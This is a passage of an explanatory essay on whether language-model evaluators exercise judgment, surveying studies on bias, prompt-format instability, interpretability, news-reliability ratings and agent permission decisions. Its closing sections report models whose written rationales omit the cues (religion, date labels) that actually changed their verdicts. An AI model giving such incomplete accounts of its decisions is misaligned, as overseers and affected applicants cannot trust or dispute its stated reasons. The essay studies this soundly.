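A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. If the model gives Julia three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Bai and colleagues found consistent biases on 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

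GPT-4 showed similar patterns in its decisions. When it wrote profiles of two job candidates and then matched them to two jobs, it more often recommended candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for the lower-status job. When the word test and a decision were in the same prompt, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in the word score. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of such a decision would be about 73% at a score of 1.

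This does not show that the associations caused the decisions. GPT-4's word pairings were still in the text when it decided, so it may have been continuing a pattern it had just started. The researchers also acknowledge that their decision tasks closely resemble the word test. Bias was weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. A fund that ranks applicants against each other may therefore run a greater risk of bias than one that scores them separately.

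Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models to see whether reasoning before the answer reduces the bias. They used 15 of the stereotypes and ran each test 50 times. The average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
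| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model and the score fell by more than two-thirds. The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so something other than reasoning may account for part of the drop. Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini or Llama.

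A second experiment used associations unrelated to social groups. The word "cause" is neutral in itself, but people mostly write about causing bad things, whereas "restore" tends to appear alongside good ones. The models' pairings reflected these habits, and reasoning did not reduce the effect in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers emphasised during training, which would cover race and gender but not the connotations of "cause". They also acknowledge that reasoning models may score better on this test while remaining biased in other ways. Either way, reasoning might do little to reduce, for example, an association between polished vocabulary and competence, and the word test cannot show whether such an association would change a grade.

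### When the form of the question changes the answer

Some US judges have begun to consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom described asking models what "landscaping" means, in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama and colleagues studied whether such answers depend on the form of the question. In one of the 138 disputes they used, Steve's policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages his GPS system.

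Fifteen models judged each dispute in nine formats. The formats included a plain yes-or-no question, the same question with "no" before "yes", a negative version ("is Steve not covered?"), statements to agree or disagree with, and a choice between two lettered options. Each reply was translated into "covered" or "not covered" so that the verdicts could be compared. A consistent model would give the same verdict in all nine formats, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

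That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a question such as "do you disagree that Steve is not covered?" can confuse people too. Four of the nine formats produced about two-thirds of the minority verdicts, but even without those four, the models were fully consistent only about a third of the time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine formats for 68 of the 138 disputes.

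A model can be consistent and still give poor verdicts. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, regardless of the facts. GPT-4's probabilities on that question matched the majority view among human respondents 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. The researchers had to fit the cut-off for "covered" to the human answers to reach 83%, and the best cut-off counted some disputes as covered even though GPT-4 had given "not covered" the higher probability.

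None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, and most were small, so newer models may do better. However, Purushothama and colleagues cite Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's finding that commercial models with a reasoning step also gave unstable answers to legal questions, even when the prompt stayed the same. Instability also allows what Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome tries different wordings until one produces the answer they want. An applicant or a court that sees only the final prompt cannot tell how many others were tried.

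### What the weights reveal

Anyone with a model's weights can rerun the computation that produced a verdict and inspect every number in it. But a model with eight billion parameters performs billions of multiplications for each token, and none of them is labeled with a meaning such as "the budget is thin". Interpretability researchers therefore look for larger parts of the computation that they can describe, then alter those parts to see whether the output changes.

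Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* to find out why the output format affects verdicts. In one of their examples, Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues ran five models on pairs of prompts that called for different ratings. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference in expected score, then copied the values on the most important connections from one run into the other. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, copying at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference. The rating and yes-or-no versions of a task shared a core of components in the middle and later layers, while separate components near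 the output handled each format. They concluded that the core computes a single assessment, which the output components can distort.

To test this, the researchers copied the core's values from a run that gave a top rating into a yes-or-no run that would otherwise have given a negative answer. This reversed at least 99% of the answers on most tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, but no more than a quarter on any task in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers mostly attribute the failures to the output components, but they acknowledge that the core's own values might depend on the format in those cases. The explanation fits some models much better than others. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examines the related question of whether a preference that matches the human label can exist inside an evaluator but get lost before the output.

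Xu and colleagues looked for traces of bias inside three open models by comparing the internal values for the same answer with and without a cue. Each kind of cue shifted those values in a characteristic direction. Adding the shift while a model scored an answer without the cue changed the score much as the cue itself did, and subtracting it when the cue was present restored the original score. Random shifts of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. The shift is therefore enough to change a score, though the researchers do not claim that cues act only through it.

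The same measurements could help catch errors. Xu and colleagues used them to predict when a cue would lower a score, and tested the predictor on three sets of questions that they had left out of its training. Given a randomly chosen lowered score and a randomly chosen fair one, the predictor ranked the lowered score as riskier 82% of the time (an AUC of 0.82). A method that used only the text did so about 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

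*Beyond Scores* (2026) examined two models trained to grade summaries. It found that their processing was organised, with different patterns of attention for different criteria. This counts against the idea that the models react only to surface features, but an organised process can still respond to irrelevant cues, and it may not amount to judgment.

These findings describe general features of how a model scores text. An engineer might use them to predict that the model will give application 4,117 a low grade, or to learn that a cue has probably affected the grade. The engineer could not use them to identify the sentence that lowered the grade or to establish that the rubric allows the model to count that sentence. The methods also need access to the model's internal values, which a fund usually lacks if it rents the model through a commercial service.

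## Association and deliberation compared

Researchers who study commercial models usually cannot inspect the weights, so they must infer how a model judges from its verdicts and written reasons. Loru and colleagues did this for ratings of news sites and concluded that language models may judge by association, giving a site the label that usually accompanied similar words and names in the training text. An assessor who deliberates would instead compare what the site publishes with a standard of reliability. Both processes can produce the same verdict, so high agreement with experts doesn't show which one the model used.

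### Six models and 2,286 news sites

The researchers began with 7,715 English-language sites rated by NewsGuard, a company whose analysts assess news outlets against written criteria such as editorial standards, corrections policy and ownership. Many sites had shut down or blocked automatic downloads. For the rest, software saved the homepage and removed menus and code. All six models returned usable answers for 2,286 sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

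The six models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, were GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and two from Meta, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model received one homepage at a time and had to call the outlet reliable or unreliable, place it on a five-point scale from left to right, and supply keywords. The prompt did not define "reliable".

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable sites, of which Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. This may be partly because a homepage rarely shows whether an outlet corrects its mistakes.

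A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, rated 916 of the sites as high, medium or low credibility. The models' agreement with it was often above 90% on the high and low groups. On the medium group, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the sites unreliable, while Gemini split them more evenly. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models depend on clear textual cues and do worse without them. The format could also be responsible, because the models could answer only "reliable" or "unreliable", and neither is correct for a site of medium credibility.

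Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers measured this by repeatedly drawing 40 sites from each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels and calculating how often the models disagreed with the reliability label. They attribute the difference to the training text rather than to a partisan preference. They think extremist language and misinformation often occur together in that text, so a model may reject a reliable conservative outlet that shares some vocabulary with conspiracy sites. A grant evaluator could make the same kind of mistake with a tenants' group whose application reads like an angry petition.

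The study did not test that explanation. The asymmetry also depends on treating NewsGuard's ratings as correct. The smallest group contained only 40 sites, and the researchers drew from it 10,000 times, which cannot make up for its small size.

### What the keywords and web addresses reveal

Each model gave three lists of keywords for a site: reasons for the rating, words from the homepage that had supposedly been decisive, and descriptions of the site's content. For reliable sites, the reasons included transparency and factual reporting. For unreliable ones, they included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias", and the supposedly decisive words included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The content descriptions for the two groups overlapped heavily, so the sites seem to have covered similar topics.

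The researchers also gave every keyword a political position by averaging the positions of the sites it appeared with, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A word attached to two right-leaning sites and one centre-right site would score (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.83. Words with right-leaning scores appeared almost exclusively with sites the models had rated unreliable. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if a model rejects many right-leaning sites for any reason, the words attached to those sites will also be linked to unreliable ratings.

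In *Decoding AI Judgment*, an earlier version of the study, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) noted that "politics" was a frequent keyword for both reliable and unreliable sites. A political topic alone therefore did not get a site rejected.

Keywords are only indirect evidence of how a model reached its verdict, because they may not reflect what determined the rating. They are also consistent with both association and deliberation, since a fact-checker who had read a conspiracy site carefully would probably write "conspiracy" too. A more direct test would be to change the supposedly decisive words in an accurate article without changing its facts, then check whether the rating changes.

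The researchers' other test gave the models only a site's web address. They measured agreement with NewsGuard using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of sites given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of sites deserving the label that receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. If these scores are for the label "reliable", a program that called every site reliable would get 0.68, because 52% of its labels would be correct and it would miss no reliable sites. Even against that baseline, the models clearly got a good deal of information from the address.

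Some of that information must have come from what people had written about the outlets in the training text, possibly including published ratings. Using an outlet's reputation is not necessarily a fault, since professional fact-checkers also look up what others have said about a source. But a model that relies on reputation would have little information about a new outlet, and it could rate a respected outlet too highly if the outlet's standards had recently collapsed. In the charitable fund's case, a well-known charity could benefit from its name, while a first-time applicant had only her application.

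The test shows that the models could often do without the homepage, but not that they ignored it when they had it. Gemini's higher score suggests that it used some of the content. Putting one outlet's homepage under another's address would show more directly which of the two a model relied on. In their abstract, Loru and colleagues say only that models "may rely" on associations. Their conclusion is firmer, but no experiment in the paper rules out the alternatives.

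### Fifty people and a pipeline of agents

The researchers then compared a model with people who followed the same procedure. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to build a pipeline of agents, which are runs of a model that each handle one step and can use software tools. The first agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Two more collected a website's homepage and up to two articles. Five others each rated the site on one criterion, and a final agent combined their assessments into a verdict of reliable or unreliable.

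The 50 human participants had no training in assessing sources. Each chose and ranked five criteria, then rated six Italian news sites, and could read up to two articles on each. The whole session lasted 15 to 20 minutes, at most a little over three minutes per site, which left little time for deliberation. Together the participants rated 37 sites, but the comparison covers only the 27 that the agents could retrieve.

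The agents identified every unreliable site but had difficulty with the reliable ones. They rejected 77% of the sites that participants trusted, but this is weak evidence about their accuracy, because the participants' verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's.

Both the people and the model usually ranked factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues say that this choice probably reflects comprehension and analysis in people but learned associations in the model. The ranking alone doesn't show which process produced it, so their interpretation relies on earlier psychological research for people and on the keyword and address tests for the model.

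The other rankings fit the contrast poorly. The model consistently ranked ownership transparency among its top three criteria, which is closer to professional practice. The participants often ranked it last and gave more weight to emotive language and the quality of the writing. If these rankings reflect how the model and the participants later evaluated the sites, the participants relied more on the surface of the text than the model did. But the rankings were made before anyone had opened a site, so they record only stated priorities.

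Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, gave a stronger version of the findings in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He wrote that 50 people and six models rated news sources, and that the people referred to facts, events and experience while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language. In the published study, the six models rated homepages without a human comparison group, and only the Gemini agents worked on the same sites as the 50 participants. To learn how models differ from people who deliberate, researchers would need to compare them with trained analysts who had enough time to investigate each site.

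### Seven fault lines

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) extend the argument from news ratings to judgment in general. They divide judgment into seven stages and claim that people and language models differ fundamentally at each one.

| Fault line | People, on this account | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
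| Grounding | Start from perception and a social situation | Start from text |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that direct their attention | Have no goals or preferences of their own |
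| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Depend on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice their own doubts and can withhold judgment | Cannot monitor their uncertainty and must produce an answer |
| Value | Commit their morals, identity and reputation | Predict words, with nothing at stake |

Some of these differences, such as the model having nothing at stake, are hard to dispute. The grounding difference matters too. A human panel at the fund also works mainly from text, but its members have walked through housing estates and borrowed tools, and the model has not. The causality and metacognition rows are different because they are claims about what models can do, which experiments can test.

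The paper supports its account by describing text generation as a random walk, in which the finished answer is the path taken by successive token choices. It argues that this process separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones. But this description covers only what each step produces, not how the network computes the probabilities. A network might make "reject" likely because the budget contradicts the plan or because the application contains unfashionable phrases, and the walk would look the same in both cases. Determining which explanation is right takes experiments on the inputs or on the model's internal values.

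The claim about metacognition is also too strong. A model has to produce tokens, but its output can be a statement that the evidence is insufficient. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such statements are linguistic constructions and do not report an internal sense of confidence. That may often be true, but the probabilities behind a grade do contain some information about uncertainty, which is why an average over the whole distribution often matches human preferences better than the most likely grade does. This does not establish whether a model uses that information when it withholds judgment.

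### What could count against epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues define epistemia as a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. They claim that it persists even when a system's answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. Suppose the fund's model wrongly rejects very few applications. A trustee who must explain why the tool library's application failed could still say only that the model is usually right, which would not give the applicant a reason she could dispute.

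This is a serious objection to relying on accuracy alone. But it is unclear whether epistemia is meant to be a property of models or of the people who use them, and different evidence would count against each version. The 2025 paper calls it an "architectural phenomenon" rather than a psychological quirk, while in Scientific American, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models.

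If the problem lies with people, an experiment could test for it by giving grants officers equally accurate verdicts, with and without a fluent rationale, and recording how often they open the application. If the claim about epistemia is right, officers would check less often when given a rationale. If they checked just as often and corrected just as many mistakes, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for that task.

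If the problem lies with the model, tests of the process become relevant. Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose several. A grants evaluator could face them in the following forms:

- Remove the budget and see whether the model asks for it or expresses doubt.
- Change a fact that should affect the verdict, such as whether the building is available, and see whether the verdict follows.
- Present excellent projects in clumsy prose and poor ones in polished prose, so that a usual correlation no longer holds.
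- Include applications on which no responsible assessor would give a verdict, and see whether the model declines.

Passing all four would weaken the claim that models depend only on surface patterns. However, the authors also state that epistemia persists when outputs are accurate, calibrated or aligned with human behaviour. If they would treat every pass as a better imitation of judgment, no behavioural test could count against their claim, which would then be a definition of judgment that excludes language models from the start. Someone might accept that definition for moral or legal reasons, but it could not be used to predict which applications a model will get wrong.

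### Consequences and risky-sounding words

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) ran a test of the second kind, about permission, on ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models read short scenarios in which a software assistant was about to do something for a user, such as deleting a file. They had to decide whether the assistant should act, ask for approval, request a missing fact or refuse.

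Six sets of scenarios separated risky-sounding words from real consequences. In one set, the proposed action was to "remove" or "permanently delete" either a disposable cache file or a file named "thesis_final.docx". If models responded mainly to alarming words, the verb should have mattered more than the file. The table gives the average change in how often the ten models chose to act, in percentage points and ignoring direction.

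| Type of action | Effect of the risky-sounding wording | Effect of the real consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code | 6 | 94 |
| Changing a calendar | 5 | 33 |
| Cleaning up files | 2 | 28 |
| Publishing on social media | 7 | 11 |
| Making a purchase | 10 | 10 |
| Sending an email | 1 | 1 |

The consequences mattered more in four sets and equally in two. Pochampally concludes that the models do not all share a shortcut based on risky words, but adds that the result does not show how each model decides. Each set contained only four scenarios. The experiment rules out a crude kind of association but not subtler kinds, because the models also learned about the consequences from words. A model could have learned that people are careful with files called "thesis_final" without representing what losing a thesis would mean.

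The study also shows how misleading agreement can be. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that requested information if the text contained one of 15 phrases, asked for approval if one of 14 risk words appeared outside the user's instruction, and otherwise acted. The rule matched the majority view of three human annotators in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did.

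The rule did much worse on 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo the action. Its decision changed in only 9 pairs, while the models moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed best with the annotators, did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that increased how serious a mistake would be. These results call for some caution because 13 of the 24 pairs about how serious a mistake would be or whether the action could be undone also changed something else.

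The models and the annotators also treated the limits of an instruction differently. When the user had not asked for the proposed action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the share of annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. The annotators apparently thought some unrequested actions were reasonable, whereas the models treated the instruction as a firm boundary. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written policy, they followed it almost perfectly. They had difficulty when the standard was open to interpretation, which is also when a fund most needs judgment.

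### Reasoning about causes

The fault-line account predicts that models will rely on correlations when they reason about causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on 11 causal questions. Each question involved two independent causes of one effect, in stories about the economy, the weather or society.

Suppose a neighbourhood project can close because its money runs out or because its organiser leaves. The researchers modelled such cases with the formula

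P(project closes) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

where C₁ and C₂ equal 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that the project closes for some other reason. With b at 0.10 and both strengths at 0.80, the chance of closure is 10% with neither cause, 82% with one and 96% with both.

Suppose the project has closed, and each cause had a 50% chance of occurring beforehand. If the money did not run out, the chance that the organiser left is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.10), or 89%. If the money did run out, the chance falls to 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.82), or 54%, because the lack of money already accounts for the closure. Psychologists call this "explaining away".

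People usually do too little explaining away. The students' estimates fell by only about 10 percentage points in comparable questions, and most models' estimates fell by more. The students also tended to let information about one cause change their estimate of the other even when they did not know whether the effect had occurred, while most models correctly treated the causes as independent. The questions gave no values for b or the causes' strengths, so there were no exact right answers, but the pattern of the models' estimates was generally closer to what probability theory requires.

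Associations between words could explain some of this, because the stories used familiar subjects. The researchers replaced the meaningful names with random strings, which have no useful associations, and in some versions added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers throughout. Other models were less stable, although step-by-step reasoning often helped. Applying a general pattern to meaningless names takes more than recalling which words occur together, even though a model may have learned that pattern from textbooks.

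The students' answers also left more room for causes that the story hadn't mentioned, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient. A panel member who knows the area might realise that a new road has cut off the community hall, even though the form asks only about money and staff. Dettki and colleagues warn that the models' rule-like reasoning may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable. Their study covered only one causal structure, and no students answered the versions with random names or irrelevant text. The instructions also didn't specify whether to consider other causes, so the students and the models may have understood the task differently.

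### A model decides an appeal

A similar contrast appeared in law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had conducted with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which was based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experiment's four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

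Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while the judges had been influenced by the defendant's portrayal rather than by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They describe it as a "formalist", meaning a judge who follows legal rules strictly.

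This result doesn't fit the idea that emotive language sways models while people stick to the merits, but it is unclear who judged better. A Washington Post passage quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' behaviour shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. If the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, the judges made an error that the model avoided. If the law left room for mercy or for doubt about the precedent, the model may have missed something relevant.

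The experiment also does not show why GPT-4o followed precedent. The model may have weighed the earlier decision, or it may have continued the text in the way legal writing usually goes, with the court following precedent. Altering two features of one case is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Adding precedents that a careful judge should distinguish from the case at hand would help, because following them would be a mistake.

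Posner has described a second experiment, on choice of law (which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute). According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were inconsistent on it. If judges decide similar cases differently, their verdicts are poor reference labels, and a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

### Exams, peer review and proofs

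Posner later compared his grades for a contracts exam with grades from ChatGPT. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports a very high correlation, even though Posner had given the model little guidance. He and four professors from other law schools and disciplines have since carried out a more systematic study. High correlation is useful to a school that wants to save time, but it is weak evidence that the model and the professor reason in the same way, because good answers tend to share several features. A professor might reward correct analysis and a model might reward organised paragraphs, and their grades would still correlate if the same students produced both.

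Scientific peer review is a harder test because a reviewer has to find specific faults in work that is supposed to be new. In a trial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an AI system wrote one review, clearly labelled as AI-generated, for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and suggestions for research.

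The survey measured opinions about accuracy, but fluent and confident writing can make a text seem more accurate than it is. The organisers also tested whether the system could detect various scientific weaknesses, and it did substantially better than a simpler use of a language model. This test is more relevant to judgment, but it compared the system with another automated method, so it does not show that the system finds faults as well as a good human reviewer does.

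According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), people made all the decisions in the trial, and senior committee members were responsible for excluding harmful content from the reviews. The system received only the anonymous paper, so it could not have used an author's name or university directly. In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ran an experiment that gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline. Reviewers never saw this feedback. An author can check a suggested correction and ignore it if it is wrong, so this use depends much less on whether the system exercises judgment.

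Mathematics has the clearest cases where plausibility is not enough. Language models can now write proofs for some research problems, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof if a person or a model has written it in the checker's formal language. The checker rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid, however convincing it sounds, so a new proof that passes is strong evidence that a system can do more than produce text that resembles mathematics.

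Success in mathematics shows that predicting tokens is compatible with finding valid arguments, but it is limited evidence about evaluation. In mathematics, a system can generate many attempts and keep the one that passes a checker, in which case the model only proposes arguments and the checker verifies them. No such checker exists for "deserving" or "credible plan", so that success does not show that a model weighs a thin budget against strong local support as the fund intends.

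### Is there a double standard?

Human judgment was also flawed in these comparisons. The participants in the news experiment could not tell reliable sites from unreliable ones, the students made systematic errors about causes, and the judges responded to features that were arguably irrelevant. Loru and colleagues also cite an analysis of 67 studies with more than 195,000 participants, in which people were more likely to reject true news than to believe false news. In a mock-trial study that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible.

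In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard. Human minds are opaque too, yet institutions accept people's explanations in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons. Zerilli and colleagues thought that automated decisions should meet the same standard, and that practical decisions do not require an account of a system's inner workings. On this view, the fund may ask its model for reasons relevant to the rubric, but it should not insist on a complete explanation of the weights, because it does not ask human assessors to explain what happens in their brains.

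The argument succeeds against a demand for total transparency. It is weaker if it implies that a model's stated reasons should carry the same weight as a person's, because a person who gives a reason in an institution does more than describe a mental process. When an assessor rejects the tool library for lacking a named organiser, she commits herself to treating similar applications the same way. If she passes a similar project the next day, the panel chair can cite the earlier decision and ask what the difference is. She must then find a relevant difference or change one of the verdicts, and she may lose her place on the panel if she repeatedly does neither.

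This practice works even if she was mistaken about what caused her first verdict. Perhaps she was tired and disliked the applicant's tone. She is still bound by her stated reason afterwards, and the applicant can still dispute it. People can therefore be held to their reasons even if they don't fully understand themselves.

An LLM evaluator that handles each application in a separate run makes no such commitment. Its rationale for one application has no effect on the next unless the fund connects them. The fund could store the rationales, search for similar cases with different verdicts and require staff to resolve the conflicts. It would then be holding itself to reasons a model had drafted, which may be good enough for small grants, but the commitment would come from the fund's procedure and the people who run it.

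Scale is another reason to hold a model to a higher standard. If 50 assessors share 10,000 applications equally and one of them dislikes informal prose, her prejudice affects about 200 applicants, and a second reader may not share it. If a fund's only model has the same prejudice, it can affect all 10,000. An applicant turned down by one human panel can also hope for a different reading elsewhere, but not if every fund in the city uses the same model.

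## The reasons the system writes for its verdicts

Whether a rationale tells the grants officer or the applicant why an application failed depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Before the verdict, after it, or in summary

When a prompt asks for the verdict first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the verdict, known as a chain of thought, can influence it, and developers train reasoning models to write a lot of this reasoning. But the model also computes the verdict directly from the application, so a detail in the application can affect the verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

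Users of commercial models often don't see the chain of thought. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead. A summary can omit factors that were in the reasoning and can't reliably recover factors that were missing from it.

A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the verdict. Training does little to ensure this, because the people who rate a model's answers can tell whether an explanation is clear but not whether it matches the computation. A model can write a convincing paragraph about a thin budget with only the budget and a general familiarity with how assessors write. Reasoning that comes before the verdict may be even more convincing because, as Palod and colleagues suggest, it resembles an expert's working. A summary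 of this reasoning may also remove the hesitations and false starts that would have warned a reader.

### Changing one factor

An unfaithful rationale can sound as good as a faithful one, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the question or the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two early tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

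*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) developed the first approach into a procedure that a fund could use. Suppose the fund wants to know whether its model responds to an organiser's religion. It takes 1,000 old applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that one includes the sentence "Our organiser attends St Mark's Church". The wording needs care because "We meet in St Mark's church hall" would also show that the project has a room, which is a good reason to pass it.

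The model then judges both versions of every application. Suppose these are the results:

| | Passes without the sentence | Fails without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the sentence | 240 | 45 |
| Fails with the sentence | 15 | 700 |

The sentence raises the pass rate from 25.5% to 28.5%. All the evidence for an effect comes from the 60 applications whose verdict changed. Some of them might have changed on any second run, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance:

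(45 − 15)² ÷ (45 + 15) = 15

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant by the usual standard. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

Finally, the fund reads the rationales for those 60 applications. Suppose the church appears as a reason for only six of them. For the other 54, the model has explained opposite verdicts without mentioning the only difference between the two versions. The stated reason for one verdict might be that the thin budget makes the plan unrealistic, and for the other that strong local support makes up for the thin budget.

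The test shows a pattern across applications, but it does not show which verdicts the sentence changed. If 15 verdicts went against the church by chance, perhaps 15 of the 45 in its favour were due to chance too. To find out whether the sentence affected the verdict on one application, the fund would have to run both versions many times. The test also covers only factors that someone has thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues partly address this by having a language model read a small sample of cases and suggest factors to test.

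The procedure tested seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model called the same level of debt an insurmountable concern in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

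The unmentioned effects in the hiring task were also small, at about 3 to 5 points, and they favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans. But a three-point effect across 10,000 grant applications would still change about 300 verdicts. Models also differ in whether they mention a factor. Six of the seven cited Spanish-language ability when they used it in hiring decisions, while QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by four points without citing it. Such an omission prevents anyone who reads the reasons from asking whether the decision was fair, though it does not prove the decision was unfair, since language skills can be a good reason to hire someone.

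### Labels that evaluators leave out

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a similar test on LLM evaluators. Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one text as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The table gives the results for 100 pairs of creative writing. The shift is how much the swap changed how often a model chose the first text.

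| Model | Shift towards the text labelled 2025 (percentage points) | Rationales that mention the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

The second column covers all the rationales, including those for pairs that the labels did not affect, so a low figure would not be surprising for a model whose verdicts shifted little. But the dates changed most of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts and appeared in none of its rationales.

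On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates much more often, in 46% and 57% of rationales respectively, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A date is more relevant to these questions, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be outdated. A reader who saw the date among the reasons could at least have objected to it. Labels that attributed a text to a human, a language model or an unknown author also affected verdicts, but almost no rationale mentioned them.

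All six models are now old, and the output format put the choice before the reason, so the study provides little evidence about evaluators that reason first. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used the same date labels on factual questions with the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a 16-point shift.

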